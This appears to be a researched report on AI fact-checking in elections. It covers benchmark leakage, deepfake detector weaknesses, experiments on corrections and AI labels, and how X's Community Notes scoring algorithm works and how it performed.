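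Part of this hindsight is in the model's memory. Lu and Setiawan asked a 14-billion-parameter model to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, then repeated the test with placeholders instead of names. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but the model recognised 42% of the true claims with names and only 13% without them. This larger drop had little effect on overall accuracy because 68% of the claims were false, so a model that always answered "false" would also have scored 68%. Removing names also removes information needed to check a claim without relying on memory, but a control model too old to know the outcomes did not show the same drop. Memory would also explain how Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81% with no evidence.

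The rest of the hindsight comes from search results published after the claim. In Lu and Setiawan's study, a model reached 84.4% on AVeriTeC without a date limit and 78.2% with only evidence that demonstrably predated the claim. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to the thinner evidence left by the date limit. On a second benchmark, where few pages were newer than the claims, the limit made almost no difference. In older test sets, the evidence often included the fact-checking article that gave the verdict.

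Accuracy is lower on newer claims, which are a more realistic test. Chen and colleagues tested their system on 199 claims from fact-checks published from November 2023 onward, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and limited its web searches to pages from before each claim. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o mini's from 74.2% to 46.7%. Not all of the drop is due to novelty, because some of these claims include images and the labels differ slightly. But Lu and Setiawan cite evidence that search engines' date filters let later pages through, so even 60% may be slightly too high.

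The way AVeriTeC's claims were selected also favours the systems. Each claim is one that a fact-checking organisation chose to investigate and was able to finish, so the dataset leaves out rumours that fact-checkers gave up on or never noticed. It also leaves out most of the ordinary true posts that people ask about, which made up about half of the clear verdicts in Wack and Warren's sample from X. A system that leans towards "false" therefore does well on AVeriTeC but would do badly on that sample.

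### What deepfake detectors measure

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network trained on genuine and synthetic files to give the synthetic ones higher scores. It can use clues such as mismatched lighting and lip movements, regular patterns in the pixels, flicker between frames, or a voice with an oddly even pitch and no breaths. The operator picks the score threshold for flagging a file. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. A watermark detector instead reads a signal that the generator's maker added on purpose.

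Researchers often report AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for labeling a file fake. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine file, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, collected from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector whose AUC falls by half from near 1 is close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but not as well as human forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

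Those results are dated, since both generators and detectors have changed, but papers from 2026 still use them as the reference point. Other tests support them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a test on AI images chosen because they had fooled people, in which the best detectors' performance fell towards chance. It also cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes, which found a similar gap.

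One likely reason for the gap is that detectors learn shortcuts. If all the fakes in a training set came from one program that saves square images, a detector can score very well by recognising squares. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) checks for this by fitting a very simple classifier to the output of a general-purpose model not trained to spot fakes. If the classifier does well on a benchmark, a detector's high score on it is poor evidence of forensic skill.

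### Compression, noise, partial edits and new generators

Platforms compress and resize what people upload, which removes the fine detail that many detectors depend on. A clip downloaded from one app, forwarded through a chat and filmed off a screen has lost detail several times. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which image detectors lost much of their accuracy after compression or resizing, and others in which they were less accurate on images from generators not represented in their training data.

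Background noise causes similar trouble in audio. Most detection research has used neutral, read speech, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). A candidate shouting over a crowd or a supposed secret recording of a phone call sounds very different. Noise can mask the traces a generator leaves and make a genuine recording look abnormal to a detector trained mostly on clean ones. Most detectors are also designed for complete files, which makes them hard to use during a live call.

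A detector that averages its scores across a clip can miss a partial edit. Suppose someone replaces three seconds of a genuine 60-second speech with a cloned voice. If the detector scores the cloned part 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the average is 0.14, well under any sensible threshold, although those three seconds may reverse what the speaker said. Scoring each three-second segment separately would catch the edit, but it would also create twenty chances for a false alarm in a genuine minute of speech, instead of one.

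New generators are released faster than new test sets. According to the audio paper, the standard benchmarks, including *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, contain no speech from the latest systems of 2024 and 2025. For video, *DF26* (2026) is a newer set of public-speaking scenes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1. These generators create the whole scene from a text description or a single picture, so a detector that looks for the edges of a swapped face won't find any.

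### A million clips

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform screens 1 million clips, of which 1% are synthetic, with a detector that catches 90% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. The detector catches 9,000 of the 10,000 synthetic clips and flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 alarms, or about 15%, are for synthetic clips.

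The result depends heavily on which clips go into the detector. The table shows results for the same detector on a million clips from three pools. The 7.33% is Drolsbach and colleagues' figure for misleading posts with a public note on X. The 50% is an invented figure for clips that people found suspicious enough to send to a tipline.

| Share synthetic | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
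|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 7.33% | 65,970 | 46,335 | 59% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

The first row covers automatic labelling of all uploads. The platform would put an "AI-generated" label on 49,500 genuine clips, and any politician in one of them could cite the label as proof that the recording was fake. For nine out of ten labels to be right at this base rate, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of genuine clips, one-fiftieth as many as in the example. Many of the correct labels would also go to harmless jokes and openly artificial ads.

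The same detector is much more useful for deciding which clips people should review. At three minutes per clip, reviewing all 58,500 alarms would take 2,925 hours. Reviewing only the 1% with the largest audiences would take about 29 hours, which a small team could manage in a few days. The case in the third row resembles the work of groups such as India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which use detectors alongside human experts on clips that somebody has already questioned.

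### What the scores mean for an election

For written claims, the tests are strong evidence that drafting and triage are now fast and cheap. At Chen and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, software could draft verdicts on all 120 claims that the team in the queue example receives each day in under two hours, for about $8 plus search fees. At the 60% accuracy they measured on newer claims, 48 of the drafts would be wrong, and the team couldn't publish any unread because nobody would know in advance which ones. But it could rank the claims by audience, review the drafts for the top 12 and expect to correct about five, which is a realistic day's work.

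Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that offline benchmarks don't account for timing, presentation, people's limited attention or the subjective way they judge a correction. When they ran an AI note writer on X, raters generally preferred its notes to human ones, but it had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. A good average benchmark score could hide a similar weakness on AI-generated content.

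Verdict accuracy also does not measure whether an answer gives readers a reason to believe it, since a sourced answer and an unsourced one with the same verdict would get the same mark. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

An opponent can also alter videos to fool a detector, whereas the files in a benchmark are fixed. *CivicBench* (2026) tests detectors of political video against two kinds of tampering, one that hides fakes and one that makes real footage look fake. After changes of a single gray level, too small for a viewer to notice, published detectors flagged at most 4.5% of the fakes, and four of them flagged nearly every altered genuine clip. The paper's own detector still caught 67% of fakes under changes twice as large, while its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. That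 is a big improvement, but even 8% would mean 79,200 false alarms in the example of a million clips. Making real footage look fake may be more useful in a campaign than hiding fakes, because anyone who can get a damaging but genuine video flagged as AI can cite an apparently neutral detector when denying it.

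## Experiments on what corrections and AI labels do to readers

An accurate fact-check has no effect if readers ignore or disbelieve it. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled data from 21 experiments involving 14,133 participants in total. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

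*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) summarises meta-analyses in which corrections of conspiracy theories and related misinformation had reliable but modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers. Cases where a correction backfires and strengthens a false belief, which once worried researchers, seem to be uncommon, according to the review of earlier work in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026).

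In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tested a correction about election fraud in January 2021. Half of a nationally representative American sample read a shortened Associated Press article rebutting five of Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The article lowered accuracy ratings of false statements by 0.20 points on a four-point scale and raised ratings of true ones by 0.12. It also helped Republicans and people who approved of Trump tell true statements from false ones. These effects are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but they came from one short article about a claim participants had heard for months.

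The effects of corrections also fade, though not always quickly. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) studied prebunking, which means rebutting a rumour before people meet it. In the last two weeks before the 2024 US election, 5,432 registered voters read an article by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot based on the same model. The treatment group's material rebutted rumours about non-citizen voting or inaccurate voter rolls, while the control group's covered other voting topics. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours. The rebuttals lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again one to three weeks later. Confidence in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points at first, but after the election the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

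In the model of coverage, delay and effect, prebunking sets r to 1 because all of the rumour's spread is still to come. But someone must predict the rumour, which is easy for a rumour about non-citizen voting and nearly impossible for one about postal ballots signed in blue ink. However, some of the resistance may carry over to other rumours. Linegar and colleagues found that the rebuttals also reduced agreement, by 0.48 points, with rumours on the same topic that participants had not read about.

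### Fact-checks written by AI

An early experiment found no evidence that AI fact-checks help readers tell true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw human fact-checks and some saw neither. The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's verdicts lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

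ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed only three, was unsure about 13 and called four false. Belief in those four fell by 13 points. ChatGPT's poor results on true headlines largely explain why the human checks did so much better, since nearly all of their benefit came from raising belief in true headlines. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure, but this result rests on only two headlines. PsyPost reported that DeVerna has since described the version of ChatGPT used as "now outdated".

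Stronger models confirm true headlines much more often. He et al. gave 705 Americans a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the chatbot about the headlines and then rated them again. In the first study, participants used a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot in random order. In the second, participants chose one version. The table gives the average change in trust.

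| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from rating them again. But the direction of the change depended on the verdict, which repetition alone would not explain. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, in contrast to DeVerna's result. This matters for breaking news, when claims often cannot yet be verified.

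When a headline was true, wrong verdicts changed readers' trust in it almost as much as right ones did, so the benefit of a chatbot depends heavily on its accuracy. Based on the first study's figures, and leaving aside unverifiable verdicts, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would raise trust in true headlines by 0.74 points and lower trust in false ones by 0.66. At 60%, the accuracy Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on newer claims, those effects would shrink to 0.17 and 0.29. The chatbots in this experiment gave correct verdicts on 80% to 91% of headlines, but their task was easier because they could search for claims that fact-checkers had often already covered.

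People updated their views even when they saw the chatbot as politically distant from them, though a distant chatbot was less persuasive when it confirmed a true headline that was politically unwelcome. Human fact-checkers also seem able to correct people across political lines. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), warnings reduced false beliefs whatever the fact-checker's politics. Politics may matter more when the chatbot is a well-known brand. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, but naming Perplexity did not have this effect.

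### Explanations, flags and conversations

Corrections that give reasons generally work better than bare flags. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts. On the misleading posts, some participants saw a simple flag and others saw a note that explained what was wrong. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants trusted the notes more than the flags, mainly because of the explanation rather than because ordinary users had written them. The notes also helped people identify misleading posts.

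Costello and colleagues tested whether explanation helps correct much more stubborn beliefs. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the reduction was only 3.8 points, although the model still said that the theory was false. Telling the model to inform rather than persuade, or to write about half as much, made no detectable difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so these changes may still have had some effect.

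Their second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8, and a chat on an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. One tailored message therefore provides most of the benefit, and it is much easier to deliver during a campaign than a conversation. Linegar and colleagues also found that their chatbot had no clear advantage over an article, though only about a tenth of their participants received the article.

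In their review, He and colleagues agree that extra detail can make a correction more effective, but they describe the role of design as small. The difference was much larger in the conspiracy experiment, possibly because its participants already had reasons for their beliefs, which a flag does not address. Someone who has just come across a rumour about polling hours has fewer such reasons to believe it. Whether the benefit of detail is small or large, the results suggest that Grok's frequent failure to name a source is a weakness.

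The same methods can spread falsehoods. He and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which language models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". There is also some evidence that a chatbot's help doesn't teach people to judge news by themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study of 67 people. Participants judged news better with a chatbot's help, but their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower by the fourth week. The study had no comparison group, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline.

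### The implied truth effect

When some false posts carry warnings, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, with 5,271 Americans, warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them. But participants who saw these warnings rated the headlines without one as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. A second experiment, with 1,568 participants, found the same pattern in sharing decisions. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

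This effect could cancel the benefit of a system that labels few false posts. Suppose that a warning lowers belief in a false post by 10 points and that each false post without a warning gains one point. If 9% of false posts carry warnings, the average loss of belief across all false posts is 0.9 points and the average gain is 0.91. The one-point gain is invented, and on a real platform it would depend on how often people see warnings. The experiments that Martel and Rand combined labelled a high proportion of the false posts, so their averages are weak evidence about a feed where most falsehoods go unlabelled.

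Labelling true posts as verified can solve the problem. In the second experiment, putting such labels on some of the true headlines eliminated and slightly reversed the effect, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. But fact-checkers rarely do this. Wack and Warren cite an analysis in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's gave a verdict of true or mostly true.

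### Labels that say "AI-generated"

Many readers treat an AI label as a comment on accuracy. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income on a mock BBC page. Half of them saw a version that ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The drop was smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The experiment ran in mid-2024, when about half of the sample had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the effect may be smaller now.

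The label also reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a policy message written by AI and told them that the author was an AI model or a human expert, or told them nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. So an AI label can make an honest article look less accurate without protecting readers from a persuasive one. Both experiments used written policy arguments, and the result could differ for a deepfake, because its effect depends mostly on viewers believing that the event happened.

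*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images. But the labels also made participants more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. In an election, this last effect would help anyone who puts a false caption on real footage.

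The wording of the label can reduce these problems. *Unspectacular Feed* also cites research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI did little to reduce people's intention to engage with those posts. The warnings were better at discouraging sharing, but they require someone to judge whether the post is misleading.

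### The liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched video of real scandals, then saw different hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation increased support for the politician and worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but mainly when participants had read about the scandal. It was largely ineffective when they had watched the scandal on video.

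The offensive comments that CNN attributed to Mark Robinson were text, which is easier to deny than video. Video may be easier to deny now than it was in these experiments, which predate the latest video generators. As more people learn what those generators can do, a politician's claim that a genuine video is fake will probably become more believable, but a new experiment is needed to test this.

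Voters are already inclined to doubt accurate news. Wack and Warren cite *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. The analysis found that this bias towards scepticism was about twice as large in studies that showed headlines with pictures as in studies that showed headlines alone. The pictures did not make people better at telling true from false.

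### Forced attention and live feeds

In most of these experiments, participants had to look at the correction. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's verdicts optional, participants opened them for slightly more than half of the headlines on average. About half opened nearly all the verdicts, while the others opened only a few. People scrolling through a feed would probably open fewer.

Lavigne and colleagues compared their experiment with people's web browsing. Around the 2020 election, only 9% of Biden supporters and 4% of Trump supporters visited a fact-check about election fraud. If each visit had the same effect as the article in the experiment, average belief in false claims among Trump supporters would fall by 0.008 points on the four-point scale, compared with 0.20 when everyone read it. The browsing data leave out text people read within social media posts, so the true figure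 may be somewhat higher.

Outside experiments, people keep reading after they see a correction. In the 2020 data, 34% of the time that Trump supporters read an article questioning fraud claims, they read another within the next week that did not question them. The figure for Biden supporters was 17%. An experiment that measures belief a minute after the correction cannot capture any effect of this later reading.

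Simulated feeds are more realistic. In September 2025, Hegemann let participants interact with true and false political posts as they would on social media, and randomly varied which posts carried a fact-check and who supplied it. Checks by AI and Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts more than checks by independent fact-checkers did. Reposting on X also falls after a note appears, which suggests that some of the effect persists outside the laboratory. But in the simulated feed, any correction was already in place when a participant first saw the post, whereas notes on X usually arrive late.

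## How Community Notes works and what it achieved with human writers

Notes on X arrive late partly because X hides each one until enough contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Suppose a contributor sees a post with the blue-ink rumour, marks it as misleading and writes a short note with a link to the county's rules. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". Only people in the programme can see the note at this stage, and they rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

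Once the note has at least five ratings, an algorithm that X reruns every hour can change its status. If the note passes, X waits another 30 to 60 minutes, then shows it to everyone under the post as "Currently Rated Helpful". Contributors can keep rating it, and it can still disappear during the two weeks after its creation, after which its status locks.

X began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It made notes visible to all American users on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December 2022.

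### How the algorithm scores a note

The core of the algorithm is a model that predicts every rating. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and uses this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- i_u is the rater's generosity, which is high for someone who finds most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have explained what they can.
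- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software picks the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It finds whatever division best explains past ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and that division need not be political. *Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives the example of a country whose raters divide over a football star.

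To pass, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. It also has to meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones.

A small example shows why support from one side isn't enough. Suppose that raters form two equal camps, A with a viewpoint of −1 and B with a viewpoint of +1, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.5 for everyone. With many ratings, the model would fit three notes like this:

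| Who finds the note helpful | Camp A's ratings | Camp B's ratings | i_n | f_n | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Camp A, while camp B objects | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | No |
| Camp A, while camp B never rates it | 1 | none | 0.08 | −0.42 | No |

When the camps disagree, the viewpoint term accounts for every rating by adding 0.5 to the prediction for camp A and subtracting 0.5 for camp B, so i_n has nothing left to explain. When only camp A rates the note, either helpfulness or viewpoint could account for the support. But the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as on f_n, so the fit with the lowest total penalty assigns five-sixths of the support to viewpoint. Laprevotte points out that one more favourable rating from a note's own side can lower its i_n.

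### Why good notes wait for ratings

The same penalty holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte's analysis of the core model reduces this to a short formula, in which k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average support per rating beyond what generosity and viewpoint explain:

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, which real ratings have to outweigh. To reach 0.40, a note needs an average support of 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.52 with 30 and 0.44 with 100. In the example above, a rating of 1 is only 0.5 above the baseline, so a note would need 36 ratings even if everyone rated it 1. With harder-to-please raters and a baseline of 0.2, nine would be enough.

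Requiring more evidence from a handful of ratings is sensible, because a few friends or fake accounts could easily supply them. But many notes never get the ratings they need. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition except the threshold for i_n. About a third of them, 178,783, had enough average support and lacked only volume. Among those old enough for their whole rating period to be over, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third. (Since late 2025, X has also run a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.)

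### Accuracy and effect on posts

Published notes seem to be mostly accurate, at least on subjects where experts agree. Laprevotte cites a review in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, checked 50 of the notes with the most helpful ratings against X's own criteria. Most used neutral language, and 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. In the wider dataset, however, notes rated helpful referred to Kremlin-affiliated sites dozens of times. No comparable expert review covers notes about elections, where official sources may be slower to respond and harder for both sides to accept.

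Measuring a note's effect on a post is harder, because nobody can observe the same post without its note. Slaughter and colleagues estimated the 46% drop in reposts using a method called synthetic control. They tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note in spring 2023. For each of the 6,757 posts that went on to display one, they built a comparison post by taking a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the comparison's views, likes, replies and reposts matched the real post's in the hours before the note. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards.

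The researchers tested the method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and correctly found no effect in that hour. The method could still mislead if posts that get notes were about to lose their audience anyway. This is less likely because the conclusions did not change when the comparison was limited to posts whose hidden notes had scored highly.

Over a post's whole life, the effect was much smaller than 46%, with notes cutting total reposts by 11.6% and total views by 5.5% (from an average of 2.89 million to 2.73 million). The effects were largest on posts where the note's writer had flagged altered media or misleading satire. This is encouraging for correcting deepfakes, although Slaughter and colleagues caution that such patterns may not be causal. When posts waited more than 47 hours for a note, their views then grew 14% faster than those of their artificial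 twins, possibly because the note drew attention to an old post.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated a larger reduction in spread, 62%, from 237,677 posts and their chains of reposts. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group being studied. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, an assumption that synthetic control relies on less heavily. But the two methods gave similar results for the same period. Slaughter and colleagues quote Chuai and colleagues' monthly estimates for March to June 2023 as 46% to 55%, so most of the difference between the headline figures probably comes from the dates studied.

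An earlier study by some of the same researchers seems to contradict both results. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examined 30,267 English-language posts from July 2021 to April 2023. Until October 2022, only people in the pilot could see notes, so the researchers could test whether posts with helpful notes lost retweets and likes, relative to posts without them, once notes became public. They also compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those just below it. Chance largely decides which of these notes appear, so a sudden difference in engagement at the threshold would suggest that the notes caused it. Neither test found evidence that notes reduced engagement.

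The results are compatible because this study measured a post's total engagement, including everything before the note. A late note can cut later reposts by almost half and still lower the total by only about a tenth, as in the first row of the model's table. A drop that small is hard to detect when some posts get a handful of retweets and others get thousands. The roll-out study cites an estimate that a tweet collects half of its impressions in about 80 minutes, so even a note added the same afternoon comes too late for most of the audience. The study also covers only the first months of public notes, when the system had far fewer contributors.

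*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable effect of receiving a note on how careful people are about what they post next. This weakens the case for counting deterrence among the benefits of notes.

### Coverage and delay

X never shows a note on 91% of the posts that have at least one proposed note, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Some of these posts aren't misleading and some of the notes are bad, so the share of useful corrections that users never see is lower than 91%.

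The share of notes that X publishes fell as the programme matured. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported a drop from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the rate for English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the rate for Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1% (reported in Chopra, 2025, *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*). Indicator's rates may be higher partly because its count leaves out notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which X never displays.

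A low publication rate also discourages writers. Indicator's analysis compared people whose first note scored just above the publication threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Having the note published made them 5% more likely to write another. That effect is small, but the system depends on a small number of writers. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes.

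Published figures for how long notes take to appear range from hours to weeks because they measure different things. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median of 15.6 hours between a post and its published note for English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours for the same interval, from a study of notes between January 2021 and January 2025. The Oversight Board cites this study and another with an average of 65.7 hours. A few very late notes can raise the average a lot without changing the median. If nine notes each take 12 hours and a tenth takes 30 days, the median is 12 hours and the average is about three and a half days.

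The longest figure, 14 days, is the Digital Democracy Institute's average for how long a note took to go live in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. The count appears to start when the note was submitted, not when the post was published. The average is hard to reconcile with the rule that a note's status locks two weeks after its creation, since almost every note would have had to go live just before the lock. The institute may have counted to the date of a later change in status.

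For an election, the median is the most useful of these figures. About half of the notes that appear do so within 16 hours, so a note on a rumour from Friday evening would typically appear on Saturday morning. That is soon enough for a Sunday vote, but too late for most of the people who see the post. These figures all exclude posts that never got a note.

### Notes on the 2024 US election

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, audited misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. X never showed those notes on 74% of the posts, a figure the Oversight Board also cites. It showed them on the other 26%, which is a poor rate but well above the 9% for all posts with a proposed note. Accurate notes evidently had a better chance than the average proposal, even on a very divisive subject. But the audit leaves out misleading posts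 for which nobody proposed an accurate note, so the share of all misleading election posts that showed one was presumably lower than 26%.

De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the election with the most ratings and judged 11 of them to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published only two. The misleading posts left without notes included selectively edited footage of Donald Trump and claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The sample is very small. It is also close to a worst case, because notes attract the most ratings when people disagree about them. The other 14 notes fell short of the researchers' standard, and the rule is partly meant to keep notes like those off the platform.

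The same researchers also collected 50 popular posts with false claims about the identity of the man who tried to assassinate Trump in July 2024. The posts had over 18 million views, and just over 20% of them received a note. Almost 15% of the rest had a proposed note that never gathered enough helpful ratings. Most of the posts without a public note had no proposed note, so a looser publication rule would not have given them one.

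### Consensus and its cost

There are good reasons to require agreement across camps. According to research the Oversight Board reviewed, American contributors tend to write notes on their opponents' posts and to rate notes from their own side as helpful. If a simple majority of ratings decided, the larger camp could publish any note it wanted in the last week of a campaign. The rule also makes it hard to get a bad note published. In Laprevotte's simulations of an attack on X's existing system, five established accounts working together could get only 4.0% of the notes they targeted published.

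Blocking a note is much easier. In the same simulations, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Real campaigns against notes also seem to work. De la Fuente and colleagues counted 24 times in 2024 when the influencer Jackson Hinkle asked followers to vote down a note on one of his posts. Half of those posts no longer have a visible note, though the researchers cannot prove that his appeals were the cause.

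The more basic problem is that an accurate note that camp B resents can receive exactly the same ratings as spin that only camp A enjoys, and the formula then gives them the same score (second row of the table of camps). Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this effectively gives partisans a veto. That seems right for a claim such as a stolen election, where belief in the claim is what divides the camps. Notes on polling hours or ballot signatures should do better because voters on both sides want correct instructions, but the election audits did not test these notes separately.

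De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that publishing more notes on divisive subjects could erode trust in the whole system. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues suggests that people trust notes mainly for their explanations, and a note that one camp dislikes can still provide one. Political notes can also be effective once they are published. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut later reposts by 55% on right-leaning posts and 42% on left-leaning ones.

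### The versions at Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta built its own Community Notes on X's open-source algorithm and launched it in the United States in April 2025, as it ended its American fact-checking partnership. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old, and every note needs a supporting link. Contributors can add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, both of which Meta had kept off limits to professional fact-checkers. Meta reduces the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rate false, but it does not do this for posts with a note.

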